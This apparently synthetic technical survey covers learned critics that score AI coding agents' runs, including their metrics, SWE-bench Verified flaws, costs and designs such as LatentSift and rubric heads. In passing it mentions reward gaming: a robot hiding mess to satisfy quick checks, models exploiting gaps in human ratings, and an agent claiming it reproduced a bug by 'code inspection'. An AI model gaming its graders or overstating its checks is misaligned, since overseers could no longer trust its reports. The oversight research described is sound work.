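# Learned critics for AI agents: fast trained evaluators for selecting, stopping and training agent runs

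## What a learned critic is and what it replaces

A learned critic is a model trained to read the record of an AI agent's work and predict whether the work succeeded. The agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling a tool such as a command line or a file editor, reading the result, and choosing the next action. The full record of one attempt, including its messages, actions and tool outputs, is called a run (many papers say "trajectory" or "rollout"). The critic reads a run and returns a number, usually one that can be treated as a probability of success. Developers can use this number to submit the best of several attempts, stop an attempt that seems unlikely to succeed, or train the agent.

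Researchers have not settled on a name for these evaluators. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "critic", while *SWE-RM* (2025) uses "reward model" and *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) uses "verifier" for much the same thing. Most of this work concerns coding agents because software often comes with tests, which developers can use to decide which runs to label as successes.

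### One run, from issue to patch

*SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a large collection of coding tasks drawn automatically from GitHub, and includes a run by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a task from scikit-rf, a Python library for radio engineering. A user had reported a suspected bug in the method that plots a network's electrical properties and asked for confirmation. To plot impedance, the method uses a formula that divides by 1 − y, so it fails when y is exactly 1. The code was meant to prevent this by adding a trillionth to y in that case, but it checked x instead of y.

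GPT-4.1 received this report, a copy of the repository and a command line. It searched for the name of the plotting method and found it at line 4830 of a file of more than 8,500 lines. It opened the file there, found the guard about forty lines further down, and changed x to y. It then listed directories three times to find the library's own tests, ran them, and reported no new errors. Finally, it went through a checklist from its instructions and declared the patch (the set of changed lines) safe to submit. The run took eight turns, which is short. Anthropic reports that many successful runs in its own trials with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, took hundreds of turns.

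The model that chose these actions is the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where training changes the policy so that it earns more reward. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the policy that writes the prompts, turns the model's output into commands and feeds the results back in. It can greatly affect how many tasks an agent solves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one benchmark's tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one.

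GPT-4.1's run has to be graded on whether it fixed the bug, even though the evidence is limited. The patch looks right, but the agent never ran the faulty code to watch it fail. Its instructions suggested writing a script to do this, but it wrote in its checklist that it had reproduced the problem by "code inspection". The library's existing tests presumably passed with the bug in place, so passing them again is little evidence that the patch works.

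### Four ways to grade a run

An engineer who knows the code can judge a patch by reading it and trying it out. This takes skill and a lot of time, and an agent can produce runs far faster than anyone can read them. People who use agents daily do look at the results, but they seldom record a usable verdict. Wang and colleagues gathered about 152,000 stretches of agent work from real users, each running from a request to the point where the agent declared itself finished. They could link only 6% of them to a record of whether the project accepted the code.

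Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the correct one. A verdict reached by running the code is called an execution-based check. It is quick and repeatable, and a confident closing message from the agent doesn't affect it. But it needs an environment in which the software runs, and tests written by someone who already knew the correct behaviour. The need for a working environment alone rules out many tasks. When the pipeline behind *SWE-rebench* tried to install and validate some 150,000 candidate tasks automatically, about 14% succeeded. Newly reported bugs also have no tests yet. Even where tests exist, they don't measure whether a change is easy to review and maintain, which Wang and colleagues count as part of success in real use.

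A general-purpose language model can also grade a run when prompted to do so. Such an LLM judge needs no labelled examples or working environment, so it can be used almost anywhere. Its main limits are speed and price, which Wang and colleagues consider prohibitive for scoring every attempt or for large-scale training. It may also be a weaker grader than a trained critic. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) reports that a trained critic picked among attempts by OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, more effectively than a prompted model did.

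Most of the work for a learned critic happens before it is used. The developer collects runs with known outcomes and trains a model on them, often a fairly small one. The critic can then score each new run in one quick reading, without tests or an environment. In practice, the training labels come from tests, people or an LLM judge, so the critic will pick up some of their mistakes. If the labelled runs are of the wrong kind, the critic's scores may be meaningless on the runs that matter.

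### Reading the scores

How would anyone know that the scores mean nothing? The usual measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a critic scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. Take four invented runs:

| Run | Critic's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | success |
| B | 0.7 | failure |
| C | 0.6 | success |
| D | 0.2 | failure |

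Two successes (A and C) and two failures (B and D) make four success-failure pairs. A scores higher than both B and D, while C scores higher than D but lower than B. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC below 0.5 means that failures tend to score higher than successes.

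AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure whether they match actual success rates. A critic is well calibrated if they do, so that about 70% of the runs it scores around 0.7 succeed. Expected calibration error measures how far a critic is from this. It groups runs into bins by score and finds the gap between each bin's average score and its actual success rate. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the runs.

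If the scores are split into two bins at 0.5, runs A, B and C are in the upper bin. Their average score is 0.73 and their success rate is 0.67, a gap of 0.07. Run D is the only run in the lower bin, with a score of 0.2 and a success rate of zero, a gap of 0.2. The upper bin holds three quarters of the runs, so the expected calibration error is ¾ × 0.07 + ¼ × 0.2, or about 0.10.

Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the AUC stays at 0.75. But all four runs drop into the lower bin, where the average score is 0.30 and the success rate is 0.50, and the calibration error doubles to 0.20. A developer who picks the best of the four attempts will still get A, but one who accepts the first attempt to score above 0.5 will now accept none of them.

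Wang and colleagues found that critics trained only on benchmark runs, with labels from unit tests, performed about as well as chance on real users' work. The AUC was 0.48 for predicting whether a project would merge the agent's code, and 0.45 for predicting whether the agent's lines would survive into the merged version. Their best critic trained with real-world data reached 0.69 on the survival measure, but still ranked about three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

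### SWE-bench Verified and its limits

Most published figures on critics for coding agents come from one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the developers fixed it. The benchmark grades the agent's patch with tests the agent never sees, taken from the pull request in which the developers fixed the issue. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already pass on the old code and catch patches that break something else. A patch has to pass both kinds. In one task, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1), and the hidden test checks that it returns the right expression.

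The 500 tasks were selected from the original SWE-bench of 2023, which contained many problems that no agent could fairly be expected to solve. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to check 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and discarded a task if any of the three found a serious fault. This removed 68.3% of the sample. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the remaining tasks, compared with 16% on the original set.

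This strict filter still missed many flawed tasks. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers examined each task and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that requires a detail the issue never mentions. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Other tests check for features that the issue does not ask for.

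That 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that were hard to pass. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, even if every task outside the audit is sound. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Grading can also accept bad patches. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites a finding that grading runs only the tests that the original pull request touched, so a patch can break code elsewhere and still pass.

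OpenAI also complained of contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the official fixes or task descriptions from memory, evidently because these were in their training data.

Faulty tests are probably a bigger problem for critics than contamination. A critic is penalised for giving a correct patch a high score if a faulty test rejected that patch. Contamination inflates the agent's success rate, but it does less harm to a comparison between two critics that choose among the same runs. It may still do some harm, since a critic built on a language model could recognise a fix it has seen before. Differences between methods on SWE-bench Verified are therefore still informative, much more so than the absolute percentages. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists further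 variants for other programming languages and for issues that include images.

### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

In AI safety, cheap graders come under the heading of scalable oversight, and people use that phrase for two different problems.

Later papers trace the idea to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose running example is a robot that cleans an office. The ideal grade for the robot would be how happy the user is after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. The user is able to judge the office but doesn't have the time to do so for every training example. The robot therefore has to learn from quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and it can satisfy those by hiding the mess under the rug. One remedy in the paper is a model that learns to predict the detailed grade from a few carefully graded episodes and then grades the rest, which is a learned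 critic, though the paper doesn't use that term.

The other problem is work that people cannot judge however long they look. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform humans on most of the skills a task requires. They studied it using sandwiching, in which researchers choose a task on which the model beats ordinary people but not experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model, and experts or an answer key check those answers at the end. In their trial, people with an unreliable chat assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points on two sets of hard questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) also uses "scalable oversight" in this second sense.

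A fast critic helps when time is short. Whether it helps with work that people can't judge reliably depends on where its labels came from. A critic trained on people's preferences learns what people like, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a model can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good. Labels from unit tests are better in this respect because running the code can expose faults that no reader would have spotted. A critic may learn the signs of those faults, but it learns nothing about faults that the tests miss.

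The labels might also come from a slower procedure in which AI systems help a person to judge, for example by arguing opposite sides. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes roughly this division of labour. Even if assisted oversight can establish whether an action is acceptable, it will be too expensive to apply to every action, so a cheaper judge model has to evaluate most of them. According to the document, such judges will be less accurate than the oversight they replace and typically weaker than the systems they monitor.

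### History before 2025

Reinforcement learning has used critics since the early 1980s. In actor-critic methods, one component chooses actions while another, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow. Training then favours actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. Developers usually discard this critic once it has served to train the actor, whereas a critic for agent runs can stay in use for as long as the agent does.

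The closer precursor is a 2021 OpenAI paper by Karl Cobbe and colleagues on school math problems. One language model wrote many solutions to each problem. A second model, the verifier, was trained on solutions labeled only by whether the final answer was right. It scored the new solutions, and the highest-scoring one became the answer. In 2022 CodeRL, from researchers at Salesforce, applied a related idea to programs. Its critic read a generated program and predicted whether it would fail to compile, crash, give a wrong result or pass the tests. Those predictions gave the program-writing model more detailed feedback than pass or fail. CodeRL judged single programs and did not involve an agent searching through a repository.

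Some critics write criticism instead of giving a score. In 2022 OpenAI researchers trained models to point out flaws in summaries so that human graders would notice more of them, and in 2024 OpenAI's CriticGPT did the same for computer code. Someone has to read these critiques and decide whether they are fair. A scoring critic outputs a number, which a program can sort or compare with a threshold thousands of times an hour without anyone reading it. A score mainly saves time, whereas Bowman and colleagues list written self-critique among the techniques for supervising models more capable than their operators.

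In December 2024, the SWE-Gym paper applied the verifier approach from mathematics to coding agents. Its verifier reads the problem statement, the agent's run and the current changes to the code, and estimates the probability that the agent has solved the problem. Picking the highest-scoring of several runs raised the success rate. But the verifier often passed over a run with a working fix, and the paper calls for better reward models for coding agents.

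## The cost of grading agent runs

The cost of grading agent runs with a model depends mainly on the length of the runs, how much the grader writes before it reaches a verdict, the price of each token, and the number of verdicts. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write and in which companies charge for them. Reading and writing usually have different prices, so the bill is

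cost = N × (R × p_read + W × p_write)

where N is the number of verdicts, R and W are the tokens read and written for each one, and the two p's are prices per token. With seconds per token in place of prices, the same formula gives the total time, provided the verdicts come one after another.

Suppose a judge reads a run of 38,000 tokens, the average length in Wang and colleagues' real-world data, and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. At invented but plausible prices of $1 per million tokens read and $4 per million written, reading costs 3.8 cents and writing costs 0.4 cents. Reading accounts for about nine tenths of the cost, although writing takes most of the time.

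### Why writing takes longer than reading

When a model reads a run, all the tokens are already there, so the chip can load the model's weights (the billions of numbers set in training) from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. The main limit is how fast the chip can calculate. When the model writes, the chip has to produce tokens one at a time, because each depends on the ones before it, and load the weights again for every token. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), this leaves the chip's arithmetic units idle while they wait for data.

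*Inference Arithmetic*, a set of worked calculations, gives timings for a model of about 70 billion parameters (weights). Reading 1,024 tokens takes 36.6 milliseconds, while writing one token takes 12.75 milliseconds and writing 1,024 takes about 13 seconds. Per token, writing is roughly 350 times slower. These are theoretical best cases, and real systems reach 20–50% of the peak throughput. In the example, 64 users share the hardware, so each 12.75-millisecond step produces 64 tokens, one per user. Sharing greatly reduces the hardware time per written token, but it doesn't give any user a faster answer.

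On the same assumptions, the model would need a little over two seconds to read a 38,000-token run and about 13 seconds to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The writing estimate is probably too low, because a long input slows down every token the model writes afterwards. In the formula in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* (2026), reading time grows partly with the square of the input's length.

A critic generates almost no text, and a small one also processes its input quickly. *A Task Decomposition and Planning Framework for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) approximates the time to process input as 2 × tokens × parameters, divided by the chip's operations per second. A critic with 4 billion parameters needs about 300 trillion operations to process a run of 38,000 tokens, which takes 0.3 seconds at a thousand trillion operations per second. If the chip runs below full efficiency, this could easily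 rise to a second.

Shrinking a judge speeds up grading less if the judge still reasons at length. Reading time falls in proportion to the model's size, but Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* finds that writing speed rises only with roughly the square root of the reduction in size. A model one sixteenth the size would write about four times as fast.

### Seventeen seconds against one

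Wang and colleagues timed OpenAI's o3, a large reasoning model, and their own 4-billion-parameter critic as each answered a rubric of 24 questions about a stretch of agent work. o3 took 17.0 seconds on average, while the critic took 1.1 seconds.

The test covered only ten stretches of work. It also compared a remote service with a model on the team's own server, so o3's time may include network delays and queues. o3 also had to write out answers to the whole rubric, and a judge that gave only a yes or no might have been quicker. The comparison doesn't include prices. Still, the gap is about the size expected from the arithmetic, and OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) also describes the critic as taking about a second or less in use.

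A difference of 16 seconds matters little for one run, but reinforcement learning requires grading many runs. A training job of 100 steps, in which the agent makes 8 attempts at each of 64 tasks per step, produces 51,200 runs. Grading them one after another would take about 242 hours with o3 and 16 hours with the critic.

In practice, a developer would grade many runs at once. Each step produces 512 runs, and the developer could send them all to a remote judge together if the provider allows it. The wait is then only as long as the slowest call. If that call takes half a minute per step, grading adds 50 minutes to the whole job. The developer still pays for every token. A critic on a single GPU (the kind of chip that runs these models) could actually be slower. Reading one run already keeps the chip busy, so giving it many runs at once does little to speed it up. At 1.1 seconds each, 512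 runs take more than nine minutes per step. Sixteen GPUs would cut this to about 35 seconds.

Developers can also shorten the wait by grading finished runs while slower ones continue. *RollPacker* (2025), which describes a scheduling system for reinforcement learning, reports speedups of 1.18 to 1.48 times from calculating rewards while other work continues. The judge in *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts grading before a run ends. The agents it grades operate graphical interfaces, and the GPUs sit idle while an application responds to each click. The judge uses that idle time to summarise the steps so far, so only its final stage has to wait until the run ends.

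It can therefore be practical to run an LLM judge inside a training job. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that training took 8.8 hours on four GPUs without a judge, and 11.7 hours with a judge running on a fifth GPU. The paper describes this as a 33% increase in time, but GPU-hours rose by 66%, from 35.2 to 58.5. The judge was gpt-oss-120B, an open model that has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. It therefore needs hardly more computation per token than a small critic, although it needs far more memory.

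### When the critic is the expensive part

A trained critic can itself take a lot of compute if it has to read every run in full. In *LatentSift* (2026), Han, Jin and colleagues counted the tokens used to choose among 16 attempts at a task from SWE-benchVerified by DeepSWE-Preview, an open model with 32 billion parameters. In the usual procedure, a trained critic reads all 16 runs and keeps the better half. Software then runs the project's existing tests on the remaining patches, followed by new tests written by another agent. The critic's original scores decide among the patches that survive.

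Generating the 16 runs took about 850,000 tokens per task, and verifying them took about 1,050,000. The critic used roughly four fifths of the verification tokens, and writing the new tests used the rest. These counts probably overstate the critic's share of the computing, because the critic has 14 billion parameters, fewer than half as many as the agent, and spends nearly all its tokens on reading.

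LatentSift replaces the critic's first pass with information the agent has already produced. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, on the way to predicting what comes next. The researchers stored hidden states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed runs made during the agent's training. They then scored new runs as follows:

1. For each step of a run, average the hidden states separately over the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the tool outputs.
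2. For each average, find the nearest stored state from a successful run and the nearest from a failed run. Subtract the distance to the success from the distance to the failure. A positive result means that the step looks more like past successes.
3. Average these results over the run, giving step t a weight of t so that later steps count more.
4. Rank the 16 runs on each of the three measures, from 0 to 1, and give each run its lowest rank. A run with ranks of 0.67, 1.00 and 0.33 gets 0.33.
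5. Average this with the run's rank from a small linear model trained on the same stored runs, and keep the top eight.

The tests then run as before, and the ordinary critic reads only the runs whose patches survive, about four per task. Total verification tokens fell by 62.1%, from 1,035,100 to 391,900. Best@16, the percentage of tasks solved by the attempt the procedure picks from 16, went from 59.26% to 60.06%. That is a difference of four tasks in 500, so the safer conclusion is that accuracy did not fall. With three other agents, verification tokens fell by 49–50%, and Best@16 changed by between −0.33 and +1.17 percentage points.

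Most of the saving comes from calling the critic four times instead of 16, and cruder filters could do that too. On one agent, keeping the eight runs with the fewest steps gave a Best@16 of 47.60%, almost the same as LatentSift's 47.73%. On DeepSWE-Preview, the same rule scored 58.39%, which was worse than LatentSift. Even keeping eight runs at random kept at least one correct patch in 93% of the tasks that had one, compared with 98% for LatentSift. A developer with an expensive critic should probably try a crude filter before building a bank of hidden states.

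Han and colleagues call their filter "token-free", which means only that no language model has to read or write extra tokens. The filter still has to average the agent's hidden states and search the stored ones. Companies don't normally provide access to these states for closed models, so most developers could use the filter only with open ones.

The same idea can cut delay. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built a "Latent Critic" that checks whether an agent has invented details in a tool call, such as a flight date the user never gave. The critic is a small set of extra weights that process the call as the agent writes it. Once the call is complete, the critic outputs a verdict of a few tokens, such as "ungrounded: date". This added 58 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 884 milliseconds for a separate 4-billion-parameter judge,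 which had to read the text from the start. With faster serving software, the critic's delay was under 10 milliseconds.

The Latent Critic's speed did not make it less accurate than a separate judge trained on the same examples. With one agent model, its AUC for detecting invented details was 0.966, against 0.915 for the judge. With another model and unfamiliar tools, both were much weaker, at 0.649 and 0.630. The 58 milliseconds measure only the added wait, and the extra weights also use computing power while the agent writes. The Latent Critic also checks only single tool calls, and a call with no invented details can still be a step towards a bad patch.

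### A cheaper ordinary judge

Developers can also cut costs without training anything. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a system from Huawei that shortens a run before an LLM judge reads it. A language model reads past tool outputs and writes rules for recognising errors and warnings, once for each kind of work. Ordinary software then applies the rules to each new run, replaces repeated text with a short reference, and cuts the run to at most 50,000 characters. It trims the longest outputs from uneventful steps first and those from steps with errors last. The judge reads the result in one call.

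Grading 73 runs with LiteTrajEval and GPT-5-mini cost $0.42 at June 2026 prices. AgentRx, an existing system for diagnosing failed runs, cost $2.46 with the same model, about six times as much. LiteTrajEval cost $0.11 with the cheaper DeepSeek-v4-flash.

Much of the sixfold saving must come from LiteTrajEval making one model call per run, where AgentRx makes several, and from writing less output. On the longer set of runs, compression may have saved only about half the input compared with a single call on the full text. Those runs averaged about 83,000 characters, or perhaps 20,000 tokens, and LiteTrajEval's judge read about 11,400 tokens for each. The shorter set averaged 36,000 characters, which was already under the limit.

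LiteTrajEval also located the faults better. With GPT-5-mini, it came within three steps of 83% of the human-marked faults in the longer set, compared with 45% for AgentRx. But all 73 runs were failures, so the test can't show whether LiteTrajEval could tell good runs from bad ones. A judge that flagged every run would have had a perfect detection rate. LiteTrajEval addresses the price of grading well but does little about delay, since it took 24 seconds per run, no faster than o3 in the OpenHands test.

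### What a critic adds to the bill

Labels can be the largest cost of building a critic. Wang and colleagues had o3 answer the rubric for each of their roughly 152,000 stretches of agent work. o3 read 38,000 tokens per stretch, or some 5.8 billion in total. The same money would have paid for o3 itself to judge all 51,200 runs in the training job almost three times.

Other projects have spent less. Wan and colleagues had people label only about 20 runs in full detail, then used those labels to tune the instructions for a group of larger models. Those models produced the training data from runs on 10,905 tasks. The resulting judge has 9 billion parameters, and they describe it as hundreds of times cheaper to use than a large closed model. LatentSift used stored runs that were a by-product of training the agent, and their labels came from tests. When labels already exist, the remaining cost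 is training, which can be low. The Latent Critic took 3 to 5 GPU-hours to train on 16,000 examples, but each was a single tool call. Whole runs are much longer and would take more.

A critic may also need retraining when the agent changes. Wang and colleagues trained one version only to predict success, without the rubric. When it picked among four attempts by an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it beat random choice by 7.0 percentage points, but with Claude Opus 4.5 it did 8.1 points worse than random. The version trained with the rubric beat random choice by 3.9 points with Sonnet and 2.6 with Opus. A developer who switches models has to at least collect new labelled runs and check that the critic still works. A prompted judge also needs checking, but it doesn't need retraining.

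These costs allow a rough estimate of how many verdicts a critic must give to pay for itself, which is its fixed cost divided by what it saves on each verdict. If a GPU costs $2 an hour and stays fully occupied at 1.1 seconds per run, each verdict costs about 0.06 cents. Reading the 5.8 billion tokens for the labels would cost $5,800 at $1 per million. The last column assumes that tests have already supplied the labels and that training costs $300.

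| Alternative to the critic | Price per run | Break-even, $5,800 in labels | Break-even, $300 in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRx with GPT-5-mini | 3.4 cents | 175,000 verdicts | 9,000 verdicts |
| LiteTrajEval with GPT-5-mini | 0.57 cents | 1.1 million verdicts | 59,000 verdicts |
| LiteTrajEval with DeepSeek-v4-flash | 0.15 cents | 6.6 million verdicts | 340,000 verdicts |

The prices per run come from the 73 runs that Phan and colleagues graded, which were shorter than typical coding runs, and the other figures are assumptions. The table leaves out the engineers' time, which could easily exceed everything else. It is accurate only to an order of magnitude, but the differences are large. A developer who would otherwise use an elaborate judge recovers the cost of the labels after three or four training jobs of 51,200 runs. If the alternative is the cheapest judge, it takes about 130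 jobs. The comparison assumes that the judge and the critic are equally accurate, and it ignores any tokens the critic saves by ending hopeless runs early.

### Falling prices

The price of the cheap judge is also falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In early 2025, o3 cost about $0.30 a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

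Prices falling this fast leave little time to recover the cost of building a critic. If a developer's volume stays the same and prices keep falling 13-fold a year, all future spending on the judge adds up to 0.39 of a year's bill at today's prices, or less than five months' worth. A critic that costs more than that to build would never pay for itself, even if it ran for free. Roodman and Bye also find that the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level ages, at about 4.7-fold a year after two years. At that rate, the limit rises to just under eight months' worth.

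Judging may get cheaper more slowly than this. The estimate comes from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, none of which involves reading an agent's run. It also holds the level of performance fixed, whereas a judge may have to improve as agents take on harder work and make subtler mistakes. A developer who always needs one of the newest models as a judge won't get the full 13-fold reduction. Many developers will also grade more runs each year, which will push their total bill back up. Cheaper models also reduce the cost of a critic's labels when a language model supplies them. Falling prices therefore weaken the case for building a critic to save money, but they don't remove it for someone who grades millions of runs a year and can get the labels cheaply.

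### Volume and delay

Speed matters more than price when a check has to stop a bad tool call before it takes effect, because the check must finish between the agent writing the call and executing it. The Latent Critic's 58 milliseconds would be hard to notice, but even one second per call would add minutes to a run of several hundred steps. A judge that takes 17 or 24 seconds is too slow for this use.

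A small critic that answers in about a second has a clear advantage when a person is waiting for a finished piece of work, even at low volume. Wang and colleagues have published theirs, so the developer may not have to build one, but hosting it still costs money. At $2 an hour, a GPU that stays on all month costs about $1,460, which would buy roughly 8,500 LiteTrajEval verdicts a day from GPT-5-mini. Below that volume, the developer would pay more for the hosted critic than for GPT-5-mini, in exchange for faster verdicts.

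If a grade can take a minute or more to arrive, as in a nightly comparison of two versions of an agent, a prompted judge with a shortened input is usually the better choice for up to tens of thousands of grades. Phan and colleagues describe such a case at Huawei, where an agent that investigates faults in a cloud platform produces hundreds of runs a day. Small open models grade all of them within the ordinary budget.

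Reinforcement learning produces enough runs to justify training a critic, and the runs can often be labeled because many training tasks come with tests. But if the tests are quick and reliable, the developer can use them as the reward and may not need a critic. A critic is most useful in a large training job where some tasks have tests and many don't, because it can learn from the tasks with tests and grade runs on the rest.

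## How a critic turns a run into a score

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The simplest critics use one of those probabilities as the score. The developer gives the model a finished run, asks whether the agent succeeded, and reads the probability the model assigns to "yes". The model doesn't have to write anything else.

### One verdict token

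*SWE-RM* uses this design, as SWE-Gym's verifier did before it. The prompt contains the whole run, turn by turn, then the final patch, and then a YES-or-NO question about whether the assistant resolved the user's request. The patch repeats edits already in the run, but it probably helps to have the end result in one place, because an agent may change a file several times and undo some of the changes.

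During training, the model sees about 100,000 runs with known outcomes and learns to predict the right answer token. To score a new run, ordinary software takes the log-probabilities of the two answers, l_yes and l_no, and calculates

score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, with the other 0.20 spread over irrelevant tokens. The log-probabilities are −0.51 and −1.61. Taking exponentials turns them back into 0.60 and 0.20, so the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The score depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. It is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.75 when YES is ahead by 1.1, as here, and 0.9 when YES is ahead by 2.2.

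The training method gives some reason to treat this number as a probability of success. For each run in the training data, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose the model can't distinguish between the runs in a group, so it gives YES the same probability p for each, and 70% of them succeeded. The average penalty is then −(0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)), which is smallest at p = 0.7, the group's success rate. This argument fails for runs that don't resemble the training data.

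### Several answers from one reading

A language model computes a list of numbers from the text, called its hidden state, and its output layer turns that list into one number for each token in the vocabulary. A prediction head is an extra output layer, usually small, that turns the same list into whatever numbers the developer wants.

Wang and colleagues gave their critic such a head, which outputs the chance of success and answers to the 24 rubric questions. Thirteen of these concern the agent's behaviour, such as whether it skipped testing, repeated a failed action three times or added features nobody requested. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as a request to undo the work, and two cover infrastructure failures. The extra answers require almost no additional compute, because the model processes the run only once.

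A yes/no token and a success head both predict success from a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The difference l_yes − l_no uses weights from the model's existing output layer, whereas a head learns new weights. If the critic only had to predict success, the two would work about equally well. The rubric matters mainly in training. Only a few percent of the stretches of work have a success label, but all of them have rubric answers, so the model can learn from every one.

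On real users' work, adding the rubric raised the critic's AUC from 0.65 to 0.69 for predicting whether the agent's lines would survive into the merged code, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.58 for predicting whether the project would merge the code at all. The rubric was more clearly useful on benchmark runs, where it kept the critic from doing worse than chance when the agent changed.

Developers can also use the rubric answers to decide what kind of fault to look for. Across the fifteen questions about the agent and the infrastructure, the critic's answers matched o3's with an average AUC of 0.78. It was best at spotting loops (0.94) and much weaker on misuse of tools (0.66). These figures measure agreement with o3, whose own answers may be wrong. The head calculates the success score alongside the rubric answers, not from them, so a run can get a low score even when the critic flags no faults.

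### Runs that do not fit

A critic can only judge what fits into its context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. *SWE-RM* tests how much this matters. An agent made 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and critics with different window sizes each picked one attempt per task.

| Context window | Runs the critic could score | Success rate of selected runs |
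|---|---|---|
| 16K tokens | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32K | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64K | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128K | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256K | 100% | 74.4% |

A run that doesn't fit in the critic's context window gets no score and can't be selected, even if its patch is correct. With a 32K window, the usual size for earlier critics of coding agents, an average of only four runs out of 32 remain. The agent appears to be Qwen3-Coder-Max, which solves 67.0% of the tasks in a single attempt. If so, a critic with a 32K window was hardly better than no critic.

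The gain in the last row is probably too large for coverage alone to explain. Going from 128K to 256K added only 0.5% of the runs, about 80 out of 16,000, but the success rate rose by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. A few very long runs may have contained the only correct patches for those tasks. Chance or differences between the trained models could also explain some of the gain.

The 256K version needs about twice as much GPU memory as a 32K version. According to the paper, the delay is about the same at any length because the critic writes only one token. A larger window doesn't add delay by itself, but the longer runs that fit in it take more time to read. *SWE-RM* uses 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. By the approximation in the previous section, it would need about 0.2 seconds to read 32,000 tokens and 1.2 seconds to read 200,000. Actual times would be somewhat longer,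 but still short enough for most uses.

Wang and colleagues' OpenHands critic scores every run because it cuts off the oldest part of any that exceeds its 64K-token window. One stretch of work in ten is longer than 69,000 tokens, so a little over a tenth lose their beginning. What remains normally includes the last edits and test results, which are probably the best evidence of success.

Truncating a run from the start removes the user's request early unless the software saves it separately, and a critic that doesn't receive the request has trouble judging whether the agent solved the right problem. Neither paper compares truncation with a longer window on the same runs. A sensible compromise would be to keep the request and the final patch and shorten the tool outputs in between, much as LiteTrajEval does for a prompted judge.

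### Reasoning before the verdict

A critic that answers with a single token has to judge a run as it reads, without writing out any reasoning. The cloud company Nebius compares this to a snap judgment. In Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* (2025), Yangel and Polezhaev instead trained a 32-billion-parameter model to reason about a run in writing and then label the patch GOOD or BAD. Because each verdict is binary, they collected ten per run and used the share of GOODs as the score, so seven GOODs gave 0.7. Selection improved with more verdicts, up to about 20 per run.

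The critic was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matched the test results. At first, the training data contained far more failed runs than successful ones, and the model soon learned to answer BAD every time, whatever its reasoning had concluded. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures fixed this. Later experiments penalized a wrong GOOD more heavily than a wrong BAD, because a single bad run with a high score can be selected over many good ones.

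| Version | Correct GOOD | Correct BAD | Wrong GOOD | Wrong BAD | GOOD pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Precision | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 65% |
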